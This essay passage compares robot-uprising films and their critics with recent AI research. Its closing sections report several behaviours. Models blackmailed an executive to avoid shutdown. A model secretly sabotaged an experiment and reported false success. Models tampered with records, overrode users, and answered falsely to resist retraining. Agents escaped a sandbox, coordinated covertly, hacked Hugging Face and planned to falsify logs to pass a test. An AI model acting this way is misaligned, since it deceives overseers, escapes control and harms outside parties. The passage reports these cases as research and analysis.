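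In 2026 Pinker published an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander, who quotes from it in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker now stresses what intelligence is. He thinks people who predict doom treat it as a quantity of power that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, an intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can't know things about the world that nobody has observed or tested. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that he needs no grander idea of intelligence than that.

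Pinker's point makes stories in which a superintelligence works out a perfect weapon overnight less plausible, because it would have to run experiments, and those take time. The point applies much less to the coffee robot, which needs only the location of its switch.

In November 2026 Pinker signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, "not a safe AI company". Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced it on 18 November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement mentions AI that improves itself and escapes human control, but says only that Anthropic warns of this and "races to build it first". Pinker's signature doesn't show that he has changed his mind, because somebody who thinks the warning is nonsense can still accuse the company of not acting on its professed beliefs.

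The other signatures don't narrow it down, because the signers include both Nate Soares, who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster. Pinker's signature does show that he distrusts Anthropic's safety branding and its attempt to gain power. It also fits a 2019 comment of his that Swoboda and colleagues quote. He wrote that one can always imagine an indestructible, malevolent Doomsday Computer, and that the way to deal with it is "don't build one." That advice is sensible, but it works only if everybody takes it, and the signers complain that a company is in a race.

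### Present harms and flattered companies

Gebru's objection is about the harm done by programs that work badly and are sold anyway, and it doesn't depend on whether machines could want power. She used to help lead Google's research on AI ethics and now runs an independent institute. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Joy Buolamwini tested programs of this kind, which companies sold to guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified dark-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and light-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time.

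At a conference in June 2023, Gebru called talk of extinction from AI a diversion, weeks after the heads of several AI companies had signed a statement about it. Swoboda and colleagues report that she complained such talk came from the same people who had put large sums into AI companies, and that she was doubtful of anyone who moves from praising AI to warning of its dangers. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch also wanted people to focus on known problems, such as biased data, misinformation and lost privacy.

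In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works at Gebru's institute, argue that people who predict doom and people who promise paradise both assume that the companies are building something immensely powerful that nobody can stop. Bender and Hanna reject that assumption and regard "AI" as a marketing term for an assortment of different programs. They argue that the damage comes when an employer or a public office buys one of these programs to replace people who did the work better. On this view, *The Terminator* helps advertise AI, because it shows a system that exceeds its makers' hopes for what it could do.

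The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, is not hostile to the AI industry but has raised a similar worry. In 2018, after workshops with a research centre at Cambridge, it published *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter*. The report found that popular English-language stories usually give AI a body, often an exaggerated male or female one, and tend towards extreme hopes or extreme fears. The Society warned that false fears could misdirect public debate, because implausible humanoid robots may overshadow existing problems that are harder to turn into a good story. It also warned against exaggerated hopes, because people may lose confidence in a technology that doesn't deliver.

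Some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) agreed. One said that the vivid scenarios of Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. The psychologist Marcus (2026) argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant attention to the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse.

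The films show a little more of these harms than the critics suggest. *R.U.R.* includes rioting workers, and *Mercy* an automated judge. But people remember the uprisings, so the Royal Society's point about good stories is probably still right.

### Do warnings of doom help the companies?

Gebru and Bender are right that a company can gain by calling its product dangerously powerful. Anthropic warned about its own technology for years and still went public at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The warnings evidently didn't deter investors, but that doesn't show they attracted the money. Swoboda and colleagues make this point about an earlier boom, in which funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. They add that tobacco and energy companies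 usually played down the dangers of their products. Risto Uuk, the second-named author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development.

LeCun disagrees with Gebru here as well. He told Forlini that company chiefs' warnings that AI could kill us all are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", because they terrify the public. Both may be right, since the same warning can excite investors and frighten voters.

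The claim that AI's power is mostly hype looks weaker now. LeCun, who thinks little of today's language models, makes an exception for mathematics and software, and Mint reports that by September 2026 Claude was responsible for more than 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic. But the harms Gebru documented don't depend on the hype claim, because a very capable system can also be unfair, and more people will use it.

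### Testing the claim about distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

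Each person was randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be, though not every experiment included all three questions.

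The headlines about catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows the headlines' effect on views of present harms, compared with reading nothing.

| What people rated about present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
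| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness if they happened (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, the numbers should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, but only the first is clearly more than chance after Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of hypotheses they tested. The one negative number, a fall of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, with an adjusted *P* of 0.051. It would have been real support for the distraction claim if it had appeared again in June's larger sample, but it didn't. In all groups, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

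This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that worry about one danger directly displaces worry about another. Hoes's wording is a little more careful than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

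We can't learn much about films from the experiments, because the participants read a few short texts and watched nothing. Most of the control group had presumably grown up with films like *The Terminator*, so comparing the groups shows the effect of five more headlines, not of decades of killer robots on screen. Participants could also give both dangers a high score, while an editor with one front page or a minister with one free afternoon has to choose between them.

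Gebru complained mostly about people in that position. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the study does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The paper cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

The limited evidence about legislators mostly goes against the distraction claim. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* records that members of the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, though they didn't rule out catastrophe. But the summit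 that Britain held in November 2023 concentrated on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think that is natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit deals with warming and leaves local air pollution to others.

Funders didn't obviously desert the critics either. In August 2023, after a spring of warnings about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million for two years, compared with $1 million for three years in 2021. None of this comes from an experiment, and nobody knows what the critics would have received without the warnings. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had argued that talk of extinction was a distraction, has since said he was wrong about both policy and public opinion. He thinks people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms have often helped each other's causes, although they generally don't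 like working together.

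## The view that the films are about people, not machines

Many scholars of literature and film think the rebellious machine stands for people, such as slaves, factory hands or a foreign enemy, or for the companies that build machines. They therefore think it is a mistake to criticize the films, as LeCun and Gebru both do, for misleading people about AI. On this reading, criticizing *The Terminator* for getting computers wrong would be as odd as criticizing *Animal Farm* for getting pigs wrong.

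This reading starts with an advantage, because the first robots were workers and the man who invented them said he wasn't writing about machines.

### The robot as a worker

The word "robot" comes from *robota*, the labour that serfs owed their lords. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, traces the word to *rab*, meaning "slave". Austria abolished this labour only in 1848, so some of the people who saw *R.U.R.* in 1921 must have had grandparents who performed it. Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own* points out that this was not distant history for Czechs.

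The managers in the play talk about robots much as a bad employer talks about staff. Helena comes to the factory for the League of Humanity, which wants to liberate the robots, and asks the managers to pay them. They think this is absurd, since robots don't like anything and would have nothing to buy. Now and then a robot throws down its work and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this a defect, but Helena thinks it may be a sign of a soul. Radius, who later leads the revolt, first does something closer to going on strike. He tells Helena that he won't work for her and that she can send him to the stamping mill, where the factory destroys faulty robots. After the robots have won, he explains that mankind "gave us too little life".

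One robot does the work of two and a half men. Jordan reads this as an attack on the pre-First World War efficiency movement, which judged workers only by their output, a standard by which the robots deserve to win.

When London critics focused on the robots, Čapek protested that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". In 1935 he read that a Moscow studio had made a film, probably *Loss of Sensation*, in which mechanical robots trample the world. He responded with a newspaper column, published in English as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (Čapek, 1996). In it he refuses "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people, or that rebellion could awaken in their cogwheels. He says his own robots came from chemistry and acquire souls only with the help of "considerable inaccuracy and mysticism".

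That settles what Čapek meant, but he was wrong to think that machines couldn't take people's places. He also wasn't entirely consistent. Jordan quotes him telling a London magazine that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands", which sounds like a worry about technology as well as about factory workers.

The historian Dustin Abnet, whom (Roughly) Daily quotes, says Americans turned the robot from a figure that had rebelled against the assembly line into "a tamed electro-mechanical slave". In 1930 the electrical company Westinghouse exhibited a robot called Rastus that looked like a Black farmhand.

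### Slave revolts, and who is afraid of them

Kanta Dihal, a scholar of science communication, makes the best-known case for reading robot uprisings as slave revolts. In *Enslaved Minds*, Dihal (2020) argues that people who have lived in ease have usually done so by making an underclass do the work. In her view, giving machines physical strength raises no moral problem, but giving them minds does, because their owners then treat a thinking servant as a tool. She compares *R.U.R.*, Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels and the film *Blade Runner* (1982) with the long history of slave revolts. In *Blade Runner*, a company makes artificial people to work on other planets and gives them four years to live, and a few return to Earth to demand longer lives. Henrickson (2020), reviewing the book that contains Dihal's chapter, quotes her conclusion that the uprising story is "not about the technology itself"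 but reflects "much older accounts of intelligent people being used as tools".

As early as 1824, the British foreign secretary, George Canning, compared a suddenly freed slave to the creature in *Frankenstein*, which was then six years old. He was arguing in Parliament against freeing slaves in the Caribbean too quickly, and used the story to support the owners. Everything Is Horrible's *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution* argues that stories of robot rebellion have long expressed white fear of a slave revolt. A film that borrows from slavery can therefore take either side. *Blade Runner* shows a good deal of sympathy for the rebels, whereas *The Terminator*, on this reading, shows the revolt from the slave owners' point of view.

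The reading works less well for some of the most famous machines. Popular Science's *Rise, O Machines* includes HAL, which faces the horror of being "intelligent property" that its crewmates can switch off. But HAL never asks for freedom. It kills the crew so that it can keep working, an unlikely aim for a slave revolt. Skynet also fits the reading poorly, because its only grievance is the attempt to shut it down.

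### White robots and a Black detective

*I, Robot* deals with slavery more than its advertising suggested. Sonny describes robots as slaves to logic and dreams of a man on a hill who comes to free them. Mind Matters explains that the place in his dream is real and is where the company stores its older robots. They stand in stacked shipping containers, and in a recording, Lanning wonders why robots left in an empty space will group together rather than stand alone.

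Spooner, the policeman who distrusts these servants, is Black. Early in the film he sees a robot running with a handbag and tackles it, then learns that it was taking an inhaler to its owner. The scene is plainly about racial profiling, with a Black man doing the profiling. Minnesota Daily's *Tougher silicon* notes that Spooner and his boss are Black while nearly everyone else is white, "even the robots", and that the white characters keep accusing Spooner of prejudice.

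Brayton (2008), in *The Post-White Imaginary in Alex Proyas's I, Robot*, thinks the robots do not simply stand for Black slaves, because they have pale faces and Midwestern accents, Sonny has blue eyes, and several of them wait on Black families. VIKI sounds to Brayton like a colonial power when she tells people that they are like children who need saving from themselves. In this reading, Sonny is the good white man who disowns the bad ones and wins a Black friend's approval, a story that Brayton suspects white liberals find flattering. The film also reverses its source, Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", in which Susan Calvin calls the robots "boy" and they call her "master".

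Brayton's details are good, but the robots in this reading stand for slaves, immigrant workers, resentful white men and an empire. Brayton accepts that they shift between these roles. A reading this flexible is hard to prove wrong, which is a reason to trust it less.

This reading also fits the plot poorly. VIKI controls the robots in the streets, so they aren't demanding freedom, and the one robot that does want freedom fights against them. Spooner's suspicion of the new robots also turns out to be justified, so if they stand for an oppressed people, the bigot was right. The makers probably didn't intend that. Woodend (2004), in *Mechanical Breakdown*, complained that the film could have explored race, slavery and the nature of humanity but became a "heartless shooting spree" instead. That seems about right for the second half. Alex Proyas, who directed *I, Robot*, has since written and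 directed a musical film of *R.U.R.*, in which Helena plots to free the robots from capitalist exploitation.

### The company as the runaway machine

Ted Chiang, whose fiction was the basis of the film *Arrival*, thinks the machines in these stories depict the people telling them. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries, and ends civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang compares this AI to a technology start-up, which also pursues one goal without regard to the consequences and tries to destroy every competitor. He says that when Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

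Chiang's argument depends on what he calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what you are doing is a good idea. Most adults have it, so he finds it odd that an AI clever enough to defeat humanity would lack it. He argues that companies do lack it, or at least that the market doesn't reward their managers for using it. Chiang thinks people in the technology industry who fear AI are sincere but mistaken. He rejects the suspicion that technology firms spread this fear to distract the public from their own conduct, because Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had every reason to do that in 2017 and was fairly relaxed about AI.

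Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agrees that companies resemble imagined superintelligences, since both pursue a target that leaves out most of what people value, but he sees no reason why this should make AI less dangerous. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, and this isn't evidence against real black holes. Similarly, many Hollywood stars warn about global warming, and Hollywood's own bad behaviour doesn't make the warming less real. Alexander adds that the worry about AI didn't start in Silicon Valley, since Bostrom was at Oxford.

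Alexander is right about the logic, and the example Chiang gives weakens his own case. A company consists entirely of people who have insight, yet Chiang says it keeps going regardless. If so, insight inside a system doesn't guarantee that the system will change course, and the strawberry machine looks more plausible.

Chiang's description of companies can still be accurate. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* connects the worry about companies with the worry about AI. It argues against people who say that we could just unplug a dangerous AI, because the AI would probably be the most valuable thing in existence and it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange. The directors in *R.U.R.* have a similar problem. Their shareholders and customers won't let them stop making robots, and people die whether we call this a story about capitalism or about robots.

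### Machines of the Cold War

Many critics read *Colossus*, *WarGames* and *The Terminator* as films about nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace by threatening to kill nearly everybody. In *Colossus*, the computer imposes peace on the whole world with the same threat. Each superpower has built its computer out of fear of the other, and the two machines have more in common with each other than with the people they defend. In *WarGames*, the computer concludes that "the only winning move is not to play", which is advice about the arms race. In *The Terminator*, Kyle Reese says that Skynet saw "all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side", so it treats everyone the way the two sides had been treating each other.

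This view fits the films well and explains why their machines so often have missiles, but the computers were also part of the Cold War. In November 1979, screens at the American air defence command showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the radar and satellites, found nothing, and called off the alert. *WarGames*, released less than four years later, centres on almost the same mistake. A viewer in 1983 could rightly take it as a film about both deterrence and computers.

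The Cold War reading also implies that the stories should have lost their point when the Cold War ended. In *Terminator 2*, released a few months before the Soviet Union broke up, young John Connor points out that the Russians are our friends now. The film was still a huge success, and more than thirty years later, in the latest *Mission: Impossible* films, an AI tries to take control of the same nuclear arsenals.

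### Who gets to be the creator

Films about AI usually show or mention its creator, who is nearly always a man. Cave, Dihal and colleagues (2023), in *Who Makes AI?*, started with 1,413 high-grossing or prize-winning films from 1920 to 2020. AI features in 142 of them, and 86 of those show or mention a total of 116 creators.

| Creator | Number |
|---|---|
| Men | 88 |
| Male robots, aliens, animals or AIs | 10 |
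| Companies led by men | 9 |
| Women | 7 |
| Female non-humans | 2 |

That makes 107 male creators and 9 female ones, so 8% are female. These counts include some creators that aren't individual humans, such as a company counted as male and an emoji counted as female. Counting only individual humans gives nearly the same share, 7 women out of 95, or 7%.

The earliest female creator is Frau Farbissina, a villain's assistant in *Austin Powers* (1997). Susan Calvin in *I, Robot* is another. In five of the nine cases, the female creator is a man's employee, wife or daughter. Cave and colleagues compare the 8% of film creators who are women with the 22% of real AI professionals who are. The comparison is slightly unfair to recent films, because the 22% is a modern figure and the 8% includes seven decades of films with no female creators.

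The researchers classed 38 of the creators as geniuses, 37 of them male. In 19 films a man builds a humanlike AI to satisfy a private wish, such as replacing a dead relative, obtaining a perfect lover or making a copy of himself. The researchers connect this with "womb envy", a man's wish to create life without a woman. That supports the view that these stories are about people, particularly ambitious men. But in 32 films the AI is a company's product, and in 10 of those nobody in particular is in charge of it, which is closer to Chiang's picture than to *Frankenstein*.

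Cave and colleagues argue that such films may put women off working in AI. They counted characters and didn't survey viewers, so they rely here on other research, including a survey in which 63% of women in science and technology called Dana Scully of *The X-Files* a role model. The films may also influence men. Cave told the University of Cambridge that Elon Musk and others have modelled their public image on Iron Man. Portraying creators as lone geniuses also weakens the films as warnings, because an engineer on a team of several hundred may not recognise herself in Nathan from *Ex Machina*.

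### Are Japanese robots friendlier?

People often say that robots rebel in Western stories but help people in Japanese ones. The standard example is Astro Boy, a robot child who protects human beings in a comic that Osamu Tezuka began in 1952. Another is Doraemon, a robot cat from the future who looks after a hopeless schoolboy. The usual explanation is that objects can have spirits in Shinto, so a living machine is less offensive in that tradition than to a Christian who thinks that only God should create life.

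If the contrast were real, it would support the allegorical reading. Computers work the same way on both sides of the Pacific, so any difference between the stories would have to come from the people telling them.

The contrast is weaker than its reputation suggests, though. Astro Boy's maker builds him to replace a dead son, then sells him to a circus because he doesn't grow. People in the series mistreat robots, and in a 1960s storyline a robot called the Blue Knight leads them in revolt. In the Japanese film *Metropolis* (2001), which takes its name and some of its ideas from Fritz Lang's film, unemployed workers attack the robots that have replaced them, and a robot girl who has just learned what she is tries to destroy humanity. Meanwhile, America produced *The Iron Giant* and *WALL-E*. In *Terminator 2*, too, a robot comes back from the future to look after a boy.

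Nobody seems to have studied rebellion the way Cave and colleagues studied gender. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, classified 115 fictional AI systems with help from critics and writers. But they chose the systems partly for variety, so the sample can't show how often robots rebel in either country's stories. Cave and Dihal (2023), in *Imagining AI*, say that cultures have imagined intelligent machines in very different ways, and that Hollywood's versions dominate in the English-speaking world and beyond. For now, the claim is best read as being about which characters people love most. Even then, a reader of Dihal could point out that a slave owner would also like to read about a cheerful, devoted servant.

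### Putting the machine back

Some robot stories are no more about machines than *Animal Farm* is about pigs, because nothing that goes wrong in them depends on the robots being robots. Radius revolts because people use him as a tool and he resents it. The story works because people resent being used that way, but a machine would follow his example only if it could feel resentment too. So if Dihal is right, a film robot's anger or longing for freedom is not evidence about AI. Soares, who thinks malice is hard to build, would agree with her.

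Other stories still apply to machines even when they are read as being about people. If VIKI stands for a government that locks people up for their own good, the trouble comes from a rule that allows harm for a greater good and from one office that commands all the guards. A real computer could follow the same rule and have the same control. *Colossus* applies to both even more easily, since its makers' mistake would be just as bad if a doctrine controlled the missiles instead of a computer.

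Dihal's claim that uprising stories are not about the technology is therefore too strong. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) makes the better claim that stories about AI are often "not only about AI". It adds that fiction lets the public reason about whether a fear is plausible, and then drop it or take it more seriously.

The allegory does help explain what the films leave out. Henrickson reports that Gabriel Recchia, writing in the same book as Dihal, contrasts film robots with a real program that had to keep a pancake off the floor and learned to throw it as high as possible. He regrets that such failures rarely reach the screen. They may be rare because they don't involve anything audiences already fear or feel guilty about.

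The two readings conflict most over what people should do. If the robots are slaves, the revolt is their owners' fault and the remedy is to free them, but if they are machines whose makers got the goals wrong, freeing them could be the worst possible response. Dihal goes beyond allegory here and suggests that intelligent machines might really be justified in breaking free. That depends on whether a machine can have interests of its own, which engineers can't take for granted the way a story about slaves does. One solution would be to build machines that are content to serve. This worked for Rossum's factory until Helena felt sorry for the robots, but some people would find such machines more sinister than enslaved ones.

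## Whether real AI systems have outdone or defied their makers

People can now compare the robots in films with real AI systems. LeCun, Gebru and most of the others formed their views before these systems could do much unsupervised. By December 2026, AI systems had outperformed specialists at work that few people expected them to manage so soon. Some had also broken into other companies' computers while their makers thought the systems were taking a test.

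### Can a robot write a symphony?

When Spooner interrogates Sonny, he calls robots an imitation of life and asks whether one could write a symphony or paint a masterpiece. Sonny replies, "Can you?" It is a good answer because Spooner can't, and neither can most people. He should have compared an ordinary robot with a policeman like himself rather than with Beethoven.

People have trouble telling AI art and music from human work. In 2024 Scott Alexander asked about 11,000 people to sort 50 pictures into human and AI work. In *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* he reports a typical score of 60%, when guessing would give 50%. The two pictures that people liked best were both by AI. Alexander had left out AI pictures with obvious faults, so he was testing better-than-average AI art. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer published a survey in which the polling company Ipsos played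 three tracks to each of 9,000 people, and 97% failed to identify which were entirely AI-made. That figure is less striking than it sounds, because someone guessing at random would fail about 88% of the time.

Neither test involved a symphony, and passing for human is easier than writing music people will want to hear in a hundred years. But Spooner's question no longer ends the argument the way he intended.

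Judging results in mathematics depends less on taste. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

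Unlike the scientists in *Colossus*, real mathematicians have mostly kept up with the machines so far, though sometimes only by following arguments the machines produced. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own part was to check, simplify and clarify the argument. The AI had outdone them in ability, but they could still tell whether its argument was correct.

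The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on more ordinary paid work. It measures how often their results on real freelance projects are at least as good as a professional's. The best agent then managed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The professional's work was still better on most of the projects, but the best score had risen about sixteenfold in a year.

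AI systems also make mistakes that a child would not. *Humanity's First Exam*, published by Kelly and colleagues in November 2026, contains 544 questions that people find easy, developed from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers repeated and slightly varied the questions, and gave credit only for getting them right every time, the average fell to 86%. Most of the errors came from misreading pictures. An employer might care more about the second score, since an inconsistent worker needs supervision.

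I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines being able to design better machines. Epoch AI, a research group, tested part of this ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. On this evidence, AI's makers still had better ideas about training than their models did, at least in early autumn.

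### The blackmail experiments

Loss of control is harder to measure, so researchers stage it rather than wait for it to happen. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study, Lynch, Wright and colleagues made a model the email assistant at an invented company and gave it the goal of advancing American competitiveness. The emails it read showed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five that afternoon. Nobody suggested blackmail, but the scenario left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down.

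The researchers tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the clash between the model's goal and the company's, almost none of the models resorted to blackmail. An explicit instruction not to use personal information as leverage cut Opus 4's rate to 37%.

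This closely resembles the middle of *2001*, except that the AI reads emails where HAL reads lips. Both machines have a job to finish, and they can act as they do without hating anyone. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room and running out of oxygen, and most of the models were willing to cancel the emergency alert.

The resemblance is also a weakness, because a guilty secret, a deadline and a single man standing in the way make a good plot but seldom occur together in a real office. The experiment shows that these models could work out that blackmail would keep them running and would then use it, but not how often that would happen at work.

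### What the testers found a year later

In a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail test. They looked for other failures in newer models by placing them in invented workplaces, where another AI system simulated the people and software. They usually ran each scenario 20 times with each model.

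In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro helps to run a research project that will remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini objects, but the project leader overrules it. In the run that the researchers describe most fully, Gemini secretly arranges for the experiment to change nothing, then reports success. It admits this only when the leader asks direct questions. Gemini interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Most of the eleven other models sometimes interfered openly, but only Kimi K2.6 hid anything, and it did so only once.

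GPT-5.5 behaved a little like VIKI in another scenario. A founder who is closing his company asks it to handle messages to his investors, and the files contain a suspicious payment of $35,000 to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 notices the payment and warns the investors from the founder's laptop after he has told it to stop. A machine that overrides its user to protect other people needs to be right about him, and it can't take the message back, though a film would probably treat the warning as heroic. Under OpenAI's published rules, the model should refuse to help in such a case and do nothing more.

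GPT-5.5 more often did the opposite and helped the founder hide the evidence. It tampered with company records in 13 of 20 runs, while DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Few robot-uprising films feature a machine whose fault is obeying a crook, though the obedient program in *Tron: Ares* comes close.

Lynch and colleagues showed several Claude models records in which another Claude had refused an order on moral grounds, and asked whether the other Claude had complied. The right answer was always no. Claude Opus 4.8 answered yes 74% of the time when its instructions said that a "no" would be used to train such refusals out of future models. When the researchers reversed the consequences of the two answers, it answered yes 3% of the time. So the model was giving false answers to protect values it approved of. This resembles the instrumental goal of preserving one's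 present goals, except that here the goals may belong to a successor.

The researchers searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios until they found some, so the rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. They also mention an unstaged case, in which a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software rejected a contribution from an AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him. Lynch and colleagues describe the attack as an attempt to change his mind, though it looks like a grudge.

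### "Skynet Day"

In the best-known real case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. An unreleased research model did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

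OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the unapproved message board in under a week. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. In its own analysis, Hugging Face found some 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

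The agents did all this for a test score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for a way to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, although The Decoder says they wanted to steal the solutions. The agents worried that an examiner would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the marking worked, and researched ways to falsify their own records. There was no such examiner, and they could have handed in the answers on the first evening and passed.

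An Associated Press article carried by WTOP reports that "Skynet Day" is the new shorthand for 22 July, the day after OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack. The article compares the news to *The Terminator* and *2001*, but adds that the Skynet of the films is not imminent. thezvi (2026), writing in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thinks readers would have dismissed the story as "too on the nose" if it had been fiction.

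The closest match is *R.U.R.*, which predates Skynet. Like the play's robots at Le Havre, OpenAI's agents formed an organisation without anyone's permission. They divided up the work, called themselves a swarm or a collective, and obeyed orders to wait. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Unlike the robots, the agents wrote no manifesto. In the earliest known message, from May, an agent asked whether the others had seen a missing file.

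HAL and Skynet fight to stay switched on, but neither investigation describes an agent fighting a shutdown. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, which they called "sacrificing" themselves, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face died down partly because many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know.

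The agents didn't all agree about the attack. One noted that "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as authorisation to continue. A few refused to join because they thought the attack unethical, and some took destructive action to stop others moving private data. Most went along, though any of them could have refused, because no agent commanded the swarm as VIKI commands the NS-5s in I, Robot.

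LeCun said the agents were doing exactly what they had been asked to do. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* agrees and calls the episode "Obedience, not rebellion". It argues that the agents had no real agency because they never came up with ends of their own, and it proposes testing for agency by whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The few agents that walked away are hard to classify by that test. The rest pursued the goal OpenAI gave them but defied its limits, which is objectionable even if the goal was ordinary.

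OpenAI's conduct fits the usual film plot rather well. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't know what this meant. They accidentally cleared the board while repairing a server, and agents built another within days. OpenAI didn't discover the rest until an alert on 19 July. It could stop the agents once it knew, so it never lost control the way Colossus's makers do. Wiener's bottle factory is the better comparison, because an off switch doesn't help an owner who hasn't noticed that he should use it.

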